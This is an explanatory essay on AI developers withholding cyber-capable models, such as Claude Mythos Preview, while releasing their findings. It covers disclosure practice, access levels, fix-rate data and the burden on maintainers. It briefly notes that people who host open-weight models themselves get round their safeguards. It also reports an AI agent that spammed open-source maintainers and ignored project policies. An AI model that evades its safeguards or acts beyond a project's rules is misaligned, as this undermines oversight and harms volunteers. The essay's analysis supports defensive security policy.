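# Releasing an AI model's findings while withholding the model

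## What is released and what is held back

AI developers offer most commercial models to anyone who opens an account, and some developers also publish models for download. In 2026 another practice became prominent, in which a developer judges a model too dangerous to offer to the public, uses it in-house or shares it with chosen organisations, and releases some of the model's findings. Such a model is a *restricted model*. A *finding* is a result that is useful to people who never use the model, such as a report of a software flaw, a repair for that flaw, a mathematical proof or a prediction about a protein.

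Most of the evidence so far comes from computer security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because attackers could use its skill at finding software flaws as easily as the people who repair them. Security researchers had faced that problem for decades before AI, and they have their own vocabulary and customs for it.

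### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

Suppose that Larder is a free code library that unpacks compressed files. Its *maintainers*, the people responsible for the software and its fixes, are two volunteers. Thousands of other programs use Larder instead of their own unpacking code, including one that receives scans at a hospital. Every compressed file begins with a number giving the length of the data that follows, and Larder uses this number without checking it. If the number is false, Larder writes past the end of the memory it has reserved, and the program crashes. A skilled attacker might be able to do something worse than crash the program. A flaw that an attacker could use is a *vulnerability*, and a working program or input that uses it, here a specially built file, is an *exploit*. Larder has had this vulnerability for nine years, but it harms nobody until someone builds such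 a file.

An AI company now runs its restricted model over Larder's code. The model flags the unchecked number and writes a small test file that makes Larder crash. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, call this result a candidate report, meaning a suspicion that a security defect exists. An engineer then repeats the crash, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has already fixed it.

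Larder's flaw is now a *zero-day* as Anthropic uses the term, meaning any flaw that the software's developers did not previously know about. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, reserves the term for flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the public learned of them, so Larder's flaw would not qualify. Published counts of zero-days depend on which definition is used.

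The company follows *coordinated disclosure*, which means it tells the volunteers who maintain Larder privately and publishes the flaw only after a fix exists or a deadline passes. If it announced the flaw at once, attackers would learn of it at the same time as the volunteers. The volunteers confirm the problem and write a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw. Here the patch adds two lines that compare the stated number with the real size of the file. The volunteers then publish a new version of Larder with a short advisory, and the flaw gets a *CVE record*, a public entry under a standard identifier. A real example is CVE-2026-5194, which identifies a flaw that Mythos Preview found in the cryptography library wolfSSL. According to Mosk, a record gives the publication date, the affected vendors, the severity and the type of weakness, and it usually names the finder.

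The hospital remains exposed until the vendor of its scan program builds in the new version of Larder and the hospital's technicians install the update. The time between when a fix is published and when users install it is called the *patch gap*. During this time, anyone can read about the flaw before the hospital has fixed it.

Mythos Preview found a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, crash it remotely. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, traced the fix to a patch that the OpenBSD project published on 25 March 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced the model. The patch added one check to code that was about 27 years old. In its notice, the project called the patch a reliability fix and described the problem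 in one sentence. Administrators who installed it got the full benefit of the finding without needing to know that Mythos Preview existed.

### Four levels of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges a developer's options in six steps: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or integrate into their own systems. By that definition, a developer who publishes only a model's findings has not released the model. On Solaiman's gradient the model would count as fully closed, as would a model whose results nobody outside the developer sees. Asking who can put a question to the model, and who can stop it from answering, helps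 separate these two cases and gives four levels.

At the first level, *findings-only release*, the developer releases findings but nobody outside the developer can use the model. Google's Big Sleep comes close. It is an agent, a language model with tools for reading code and running tests, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and its vulnerability research team Project Zero. According to Google's *A summer of security*, Big Sleep found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024. That flaw was in SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. In 2025 it found a second SQLite flaw, which, according to Google Cloud, only attackers knew about and were about to use. Google announced the result but, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, refused to share any details of how Big Sleep had stopped the attack.

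Google has since begun using Big Sleep routinely. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes a pipeline, automatic since April 2026, in which Big Sleep reviews each day's changes to V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It writes a test case for any bug it finds, and another Google system files the report in Chrome's issue tracker. From April to September, the pipeline produced 441 reports, of which 45 concerned vulnerabilities, were not duplicates and led to at least one fix. Fuzzilli, a conventional tool that runs automatically generated programs in V8 to find bugs, produced 37 reports that met the same criteria.

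Big Sleep is an imperfect example, though. V8 is Google's own code, so these findings go from one Google team to another, and outsiders mostly receive them as browser updates. The SQLite cases are better examples because SQLite is not Google's code. Google also presents Big Sleep as a tool for its own security work, not as a model too dangerous to release, and it sells a different security agent, CodeMender (Poireault, July 2026, *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*). So Big Sleep is good evidence that a developer can keep such an arrangement going for two years, but weak evidence about whether it could do so with a model that many outsiders badly want to use.

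With *vetted access*, approved organisations or people use a restricted model under conditions. They choose their own targets, write their own instructions and read the raw output, but the model stays on servers run by its developer or a cloud provider. Claude Mythos Preview is the standard example.

*Public access with safeguards* lets anyone use the model through the developer's service, while other software screens the requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how little can separate this level from vetted access. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on this one's outputs). When a classifier detects such a request,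 an older and weaker model answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones because Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously. The current version is Claude Fable 5.2. A developer can also tighten or end this kind of access. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time after a US government directive, then restored them.

At the last level, *open weights*, anyone can download the model's trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way after a delay. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, and would give access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Z.ai also acknowledged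 that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. The model's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. The model refuses some requests, but this offers little protection. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, noted in its assessment of the previous version, GLM-5.2, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards.

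A developer that has released only a model's findings can later move to any other level of access. It can also end vetted or public access by closing accounts, but it cannot take back weights that people have already copied. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has some reason to start with the most restricted level.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing together with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The programme's twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in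 usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train to break into computers. According to Mosk, the ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It was the first model to complete every step, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. In Anthropic's own comparison, reprinted by Willison, the earlier Claude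 Opus 4.6 turned already patched Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Earlier models could already find many flaws, and Mythos Preview differed largely in how often it could exploit them. Anthropic wrote in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

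Glasswing combines two of the levels, although writers often treat it as a single experiment in restricted release. The partners have vetted access. They run the model on their own code, read the results and fix their own products, and they may also scan open-source software. Cloudflare, for instance, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity.

Anthropic has itself run Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. Normally, its staff or an outside security firm reproduces a flaw before writing to the maintainers. Some maintainers asked for reports without that check, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by late May. Maintainers who have not obtained access to the model by another route are on the findings-only level. They get a report but cannot ask the model whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere in their code or whether their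 patch closes the hole.

Anthropic told the public even less. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had those details in April.

The more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found in the first weeks are evidence about vetted access. Only the open-source scan tests what findings can achieve when their recipients do not have the model. Some people were on neither level. Mosk points out that Anthropic's terms excluded companies under Chinese or Russian control, and that independent researchers, who earn bounties for valid reports of vulnerabilities in other companies' software, had only public models. Anthropic has since widened access,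 and in October it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three tiers.

### Kinds of finding

People outside the developer can do very different things with a finding, depending on its kind.

| Finding | What it contains | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The place of a flaw and what triggers it | Confirm the flaw and write a fix, or start work on an exploit |
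| Patch | Changed code | Install it, or compare it with the old code to see where the flaw was |
| Exploit | A working program or input | Show that a flaw matters, test a defence, or attack a machine that lacks the patch |
| Analysis | An account of how a flaw arises and how someone could use it | Look for similar flaws in other software |
| Proof | A chain of reasoning for a stated claim | Check every step, then build on the claim |
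| Prediction | A claim that still needs a test | Run the test, or act on the claim at some risk |
| Design | Instructions for making something | Make it, given the equipment and skill |

Pesoli and colleagues object to counting all security results as "bugs", since each kind has its own buyers, prices and ways of going wrong. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day. That price was for an exclusive, working exploit, and a report of a suspected flaw would have earned far less. Defenders want exploits because a busy maintainer who sees one work knows that the flaw is real and deserves attention. A working exploit is therefore both the most convincing evidence a finder can send privately and the most dangerous thing to publish before a patch. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave technical details only for flaws that maintainers had already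 patched, and described exploits for some of those.

Findings also differ in how far a reader must trust the model. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing where it came from, and a maintainer can read and test a patch. A prediction needs outside evidence. Mythos 5 proposed a new mechanism for a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, which was only a plausible idea until, as Anthropic reports, a laboratory working independently on the same problem corroborated it. Designs take still more work to check. In a drug design test, Mythos 5 produced strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins, and Anthropic's scientists are still investigating them.

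In biology, too, a single finding can be much less dangerous than the ability that produced it. Anthropic had its models predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell that researchers use in gene therapy. One such prediction helps with one therapy, but the company worried that the general ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

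## The case for releasing findings only, and what "stable" would require

If a single finding is much less dangerous than the model behind it, a developer seems to have a way out of an unpleasant choice. Publishing a model like Mythos Preview would give attackers the same tool as defenders. Locking it away would leave in place thousands of flaws that it could have found. Releasing only the findings looks like a way to get the flaws fixed without giving attackers the tool. The argument for doing so has four premises:

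1. The findings carry most of the model's benefit.
2. The findings do not hand over the capability that produced them.
3. Fixes arrive before attackers find the same flaws or obtain an equally capable model.
4. Whoever holds the model chooses well what to release and remains willing and permitted to release it, and outsiders can check this.

The premise about benefit is most plausible for widely used software. One patch to Larder, the imaginary file-unpacking library, protects every program that uses it, including the hospital's. But a developer can publish findings only about things it can see and thinks to examine, and it cannot see the hospital's private code or network layout. Some uses of a model also produce no findings to publish. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's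 email account, which is help the bank could not have got from a list of findings.

It seems almost obvious that a single report does not pass on the model's capability, since it describes one flaw and does not help anyone find the next. But a few thousand reports together show what kinds of mistake the model can find and how it explains them, and a rival could use them to train its own model. The risk probably depends on what the developer publishes, because a patch alone contains much less of the model's reasoning than a full analysis.

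Defenders start with an advantage because the developer can warn maintainers privately, while attackers still have to find the flaw themselves. They can lose that advantage if an attacker rediscovers a particular flaw before users install the fix, or if someone builds or steals an equally capable model, which makes all the remaining flaws easier to find. A developer has little control over either. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

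A single holder can keep back a result that would do more harm than good, and nobody can do that once the model is public. But the holder has interests of its own. An AI company gains more from findings that impress customers than from dull ones in old code, and it may come to prefer selling access. A government may order it to stop releasing findings, or want some flaws kept secret for its own spies to use. Outsiders see only what the holder releases, so they cannot easily tell what it left out.

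### Three senses of "stable"

Even if all four premises hold today, they may not hold next year. People who ask whether the arrangement is stable can also mean different things.

They may mean that *the capability stays inside*. In this sense, the arrangement fails if someone steals the model's weights or a rival reproduces the model's skills by training on its published findings.

They may mean that *the head start lasts long enough to be used*. How long is enough depends on how quickly people fix things. Suppose the head start lasts H months and a flaw takes F months to get from discovery to an installed fix. Then only flaws the model finds in the first H − F months get fixed in time. If Larder's volunteers need one month to write a patch and the hospital needs three to install it, F is four, and a six-month head start leaves only two months of useful searching. It doesn't help users whose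 fixes take longer than six months, unless they can protect themselves in some other way.

Or they may mean that *the arrangement survives commercial and political pressure*. In this sense, it fails if the developer gives way to customers, rivals or officials while the danger remains. It can still end once the danger has passed, and Anthropic has said that it wants to offer models of this class to everyone once it has much stronger safeguards.

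A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later, so the company did not keep the capability in-house even for the short time it intended. A rival's open-weight model can also end a developer's head start without a leak.

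The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went differently. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) on 1 August. According to Willison (2026), writing the same day, the results came from an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI was already calling its next major model. By 4 September, OpenAI had begun to release Astra in stages, after concern about its hacking skill had delayed the launch earlier in the year (The Next Web, 2026). For about five weeks, the public had some of Astra's findings but not the model. This period ended because OpenAI had always planned to sell Astra, so it is poor evidence of how a real policy of withholding a model would fare under pressure.

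### From GPT-2 to access for defenders

OpenAI had held back a language model once before. In February 2019 it announced four sizes of GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the next size in May, another in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as gaining time to test the model, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

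The May release also included text generated by all four sizes of the model, including the two OpenAI was still withholding, so that researchers could train software to recognise such text. This was an early case of publishing a restricted model's outputs for defence. Four universities and institutes studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, an early form of vetted access.

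OpenAI found very little misuse during those nine months. That is weak evidence that the delay worked, because GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous, and because OpenAI mostly watched public forums, where state-backed groups would not show themselves. The delay did show that a head start can be short, since a student at the Technical University of Munich and a group at Brown University independently reproduced GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. The Munich student decided not to publish the copy, but the Brown group published theirs, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work because OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller version.

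*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a different kind of control, in which people use a model at arm's length, with limits on how they use it and safeguards against modifying or reproducing it. This is possible because a trained model is both information, in a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that a developer can let people use without giving them the file. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers for approved users. GPT-2 did not qualify because OpenAI had only chosen which information to publish. Shevlane thought this a poor way to control a technology that people can use for good or ill. People either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it however they like, so no amount of information allows only the good uses. The developer also cannot take the information back, and those who receive it can pass it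 on.

This objection seems to apply to findings too, since they are information, but Shevlane accepts that selective disclosure works well for facts, such as a patient's medical data or the number of warheads a country has. A finding is therefore safer to publish the more it resembles a fact and the less it resembles a set of instructions. Shevlane also mentions an early case in which findings-only release worked. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about the structure of proteins associated with COVID-19, but did not build a service that would let them use the model themselves.

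The more recent *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends *differential access*, which means arranging access to AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders gain more than attackers do. Under this approach, a model's owner would promote weaker models widely, choose users of stronger ones carefully, and refuse almost everyone access to the strongest. In that last case, the owner could still tell important defenders about flaws the model finds, or carry out simulated attacks on their systems and report the weaknesses. The report called this situation hypothetical, but Anthropic was in a very similar one less than a year later.

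*Asymmetry by Design* also lists what might go wrong. A realistic simulated attack may require letting the model's owner into a power company's most sensitive systems. If a government runs the service, the companies it helps may worry that it will keep knowledge of their flaws for its own use. A private developer may not want to bear the cost, or may charge so much that the organisations most in need cannot afford it.

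### Open release and releasing nothing

Supporters of open release can cite each of these problems as a reason to give people the model itself. The hospital's technicians could then search their own private code without asking anyone. Independent researchers could look for faults in the model, and no company would decide alone whose software is worth protecting. Groups that a developer overlooks would also benefit. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of open-source language models, which people can adapt to languages with little written text to train on.

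Releasing a model openly so that more people can defend themselves also gives it to attackers on the same day. According to *Asymmetry by Design*, many defenders lack the money and expertise to use AI even when it is available to them. An attacker needs only one unrepaired system, while a defender such as a hospital has to find its flaws, fix them and keep its machines running in the meantime. Open release might still favour defenders in the long run, but the first months after release look dangerous.

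The objection about concentrated power is harder to answer. Shevlane replies that open release lets people use a model but gives them no say over how others use it, and that those who already have power may gain the most from it. Making handcuffs freely available, for example, has not spread the power to arrest people, because the law still gives that power to the police. Shevlane would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* similarly suggests a neutral board to decide who receives a model early, partly so that testers can report bad results without fear of losing access. These are good answers only if such bodies exist and have authority over the developer, because otherwise the company still decides who gets access.

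If the developer releases nothing, no report can leak, attackers have no patch to study, and rivals have no outputs to train on. But Larder's nine-year-old flaw will also remain, and the hospital is protected only until someone else finds it. Attackers may steal a strong model, build one, or use an open-weight model that is slightly behind. *Asymmetry by Design* calls the resulting danger "offensive overhang", in which attackers have the new capability and defenders have had no help preparing for it. For flaws that somebody can fix, this is a strong reason to release at least the findings.

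### A proof, a patch and a biological result

The argument works best for mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to one of the best-known open problems in the field. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. The proof shows that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

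The model behind the agents was unreleased. OpenAI had begun training it on 28 August and was still training it when the proof appeared. Quanta Magazine also reported that the public could not use it, and on 6 October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* still called it an internal model. OpenAI presented the model as unfinished, not as too dangerous to release. The case shows that a finding can be complete without the model that produced it, but not that a developer will withhold a finished model it could sell.

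Nearly everything the argument needs is in place here. A reader gets the whole result, and anyone can run the Lean check. Finding the proof took roughly 130 billion tokens, the units of text that a model writes. At the public Astra prices that Willison (2026) used in commenting on the result, that comes to about $6.5 million, and readers pay none of it. There is nothing to fix, so there is no race against attackers, and knowing the proof does not help anyone to harm other people. (Mathematics that bears on encryption is a different matter.)

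Even so, a proof may be less useful without a model than it first appears. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 results in the October release, only some of which came with Lean versions. The release warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), and Aaronson added that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and asked Astra to piece together the main claims. The Lean check established that the result was true, but Moshkovitz needed a model to begin to see why, and she could get one only because OpenAI had released Astra a month before.

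The Navier–Stokes proof also shows that a rumour can be enough to start a rival search. OpenAI began its effort after hearing that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved two of the great open problems. They had actually solved a related problem. Willison suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may now be enough to make a company spend millions of dollars on reaching it first. In mathematics, whoever loses such a race loses credit, but a race to find an unpatched software flaw could do much greater harm to the people who use the software.

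A patch is a harder case than a proof. The two lines that repair Larder are just as complete, but they also show attackers what is wrong with the version the hospital is still running. The developer cannot withhold that information and still publish the fix, because both are in the same two lines. Whether the patch does more good than harm depends on whether users install it before attackers learn to exploit what it reveals, so the argument here rests almost entirely on the premise that they will.

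Some biological results may have no fix to wait for. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a certain change would make a known virus more dangerous. No maintainer can correct the virus, and a vaccine, if one is possible, would take far longer to reach people than a software update. Withholding the model would not help, because the finding itself is dangerous. The developer would have to keep the finding secret or share it only with people who could work on a defence. *Asymmetry by Design* allows for something similar in software, where an owner may need to limit what it discloses about a flaw that is very hard to fix. Findings-only release can accommodate such exceptions, but only if the developer recognises them before publishing, and outsiders will find it hard to judge decisions about results they are not allowed to see.

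## How a bug found by a restricted model gets fixed

A bug report about Larder protects nobody until the project's two volunteers act on it. So for software, the premise that findings provide most of a model's benefit depends on how many findings lead to a fix. Anthropic's scan of open-source code provides unusually detailed evidence on this, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard with a count for each step from discovery to patch.

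### From candidate to patch

In the year to 2 November 2026, Mythos Preview and other Claude models produced 37,966 candidates, or suspected flaws that nobody had yet checked.

Anthropic has six outside security firms check some of the bugs the restricted model finds before it reports them, and sends others to maintainers unchecked. It then records whether the maintainer replies and whether a fix appears.

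| Step | Findings | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude produces a candidate | 37,966 | |
| An outside firm reviews it | 6,376 | 83% of candidates |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 | 6% of reviewed findings |
| The maintainer gets a report after review | 1,862 | 69% of confirmed findings |
| The maintainer gets a report by either route | 5,087 | 87% of candidates |
| The maintainer replies | 3,635 | 29% of reports |
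| The maintainer releases a patch | 629 | 88% of reports |

About 28,000 candidates, or three quarters of the total, were stuck in a backlog, having gone neither to a firm nor to a maintainer. The backlog is growing. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gave totals of just over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews. Over roughly the next month, the models added nearly 9,000 candidates, while reviewers got through a few hundred.

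The firms confirmed 6,009 findings but had not reported 4,147 of them to a maintainer. Some are still waiting because Anthropic and the firms lack the staff to report them. Others may never need a report because someone else had already reported the same bug.

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, whose maintainers answered 71% of them and patched 12%. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gives Anthropic's figures for 22 May, when the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. The patched share has roughly doubled since then, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

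Maintainers have only recently learned of some of those flaws, because they had received more than two thirds of the reports since May. Anthropic also misses some fixes, because projects can repair a flaw without announcing it. But it counts a patch as soon as the project releases it, even if a hospital that uses the software has not installed it.

The number of advisories is a poor measure of how many bugs have been fixed. The findings had 733 identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories), more than the number of patches. One finding can have both kinds, and a project can get an identifier before it has a fix.

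### What the 94.2% measures

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. If the same rate held for all 37,966 candidates, Claude would have found nearly 36,000 real flaws, but there are good reasons to doubt that estimate.

Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. Those counted as "valid" include bugs that somebody had already reported, and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is hard to reach. The firms judge validity before the maintainers have seen the report, and they can be wrong. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

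Mythos Preview is less reliable at rating a bug's severity than at finding real bugs. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity.

On 5 November, an automated email from Anthropic sent the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, what it said were 45 security vulnerabilities. Nobody had reviewed the findings. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 (91%) identified real problems, which is close to the firms' rate. But the maintainers accepted only five of these as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as "just bugs". Of the remaining four findings, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned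 about.

So the unreviewed candidates may well be mostly real bugs but not mostly vulnerabilities. This evidence comes from one project, curl, which had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, and Claude had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low in severity. Even so, low-severity findings are probably common among the candidates still waiting, since the firms get the serious ones first.

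### Fix rates in different programmes

Anthropic's 12% is hard to judge without a comparison. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected fix rates from programmes that report bugs to the owners of code. Several of these programmes used no language models. Project Zero's reports came mainly from human researchers, OSS-Fuzz tests enrolled projects with automatically generated inputs, and syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel.

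| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Google Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Google Big Sleep | Selected | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
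| Anthropic, after review by a firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, on the bounty site HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

(The survey divides Anthropic's reports between the two routes slightly differently from the dashboard.)

Maintainers fixed 82 of the 87 flaws Big Sleep reported, even though they could not use the agent themselves, which is encouraging for findings-only release. They fixed a far smaller share of the reports from bulk programmes. However, syzbot's rate covers 2019 to 2023, so projects were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before language models were used to produce them.

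Lbath and colleagues warn that how a report arrives cannot by itself explain these differences, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Age alone could matter a great deal, since developers had about three years before the count to fix the bugs in the oldest Project Zero reports, but only a few days for some of Anthropic's.

Comparing Anthropic's two routes looks fairer, since the same company sends both kinds of report, but the reports differ in severity. In the May figures, about three quarters of the reviewed reports concerned high or critical flaws, against about 15% of the direct ones. Maintainers had patched 14% of the high and critical flaws by then, and 2% of the rest. Some of the gap between 25% and 5% must therefore come from maintainers fixing the worst flaws first, though review may well also make a report easier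 to act on.

If maintainers choose sensibly which flaws to fix, the ones they leave are mostly the least important, so less of the benefit is lost than the 88% of reports without a patch would suggest.

### Owners who scan their own code

In early 2026, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, received findings from Anthropic. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic staff ran Claude Opus 4.6 over nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files. They checked the first crash carefully and submitted it with a proposed patch, and by then Claude had produced fifty more crashes. Mozilla told them to stop checking each one and send everything. They sent 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high in severity. Mozilla fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148.

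Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview on its own code, and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. The increase may be due both to Mozilla having the tool and to Mythos Preview being a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, and nobody has published a test that separates the two effects. The earlier episode is at least as interesting, because Mozilla dealt with most of a large batch of unchecked reports from somebody else's model. Unlike Larder, which has two volunteers, Mozilla has paid engineers and a working system for sorting bugs.

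In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, through a product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. Opus 4.7 is publicly available and weaker than Mythos Preview at this work, but its users patched over three times as many flaws in those weeks as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. The companies' flaws may also have been easier or less serious, since fewer outsiders have looked at private code.

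Public vulnerability records also suggest that the owners of code have gained most from AI discovery so far. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many CVE records for their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose by a factor of only 1.6, although they had been growing faster than the vendors' records since 2022. Few records name the tool that found the flaw, however, so other causes may have contributed.

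The security team of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, first received scans of two projects that outsiders had run with Mythos. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes these scans as specific and detailed enough to be useful. They persuaded the foundation to get the tool, and it began scanning its own projects with the help of a donation from Anthropic.

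### What a report costs the maintainer

Maintainers have complained about AI-generated reports since before restricted models existed. At first they complained that the reports were wrong. In 2025 the curl project confirmed only about 5% of the vulnerability reports it received, according to figures Lbath and colleagues collected. By October 2026, Stenberg was describing a large volume of good reports.

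More accurate reports can mean more work, because a maintainer can close a false report but has to fix a real bug. Curl received its 45 findings in one email. Stenberg posted them as separate public issues, mostly by hand, over several days to avoid overwhelming the team. He found the reports far too long, even for simple problems, and thought that people still write much better ones. Thirteen days after the email, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. No user had ever run into most of them. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

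A programme with a high fix rate can also cause resentment among maintainers. Google's Big Sleep had the best fix rate in the survey, but in late 2025 the volunteers who maintain FFmpeg, a library that a great deal of video software relies on, complained publicly that Google was sending them the flaws Big Sleep found but no patches or money. Google decided what to look for and when to report it, and the volunteers had to do the repairs unpaid.

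Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, which was the opposite of what Mozilla had wanted. In May, high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates the time needed, since it can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and those were a small minority. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company discovered in the autumn that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates, so some maintainers had been reading about the same bug more than once.

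Restricted models cause only part of this burden. The Apache team notes that anyone can now run a capable model on a project's code and forward whatever it produces. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes an AI agent that posted an apology to a project, promising to get better at reading such projects' policies before contributing. A developer that withholds its model and sends careful reports therefore competes with less careful people for the same few hours of maintainers' time.

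### Fewer reports, better reports and more help

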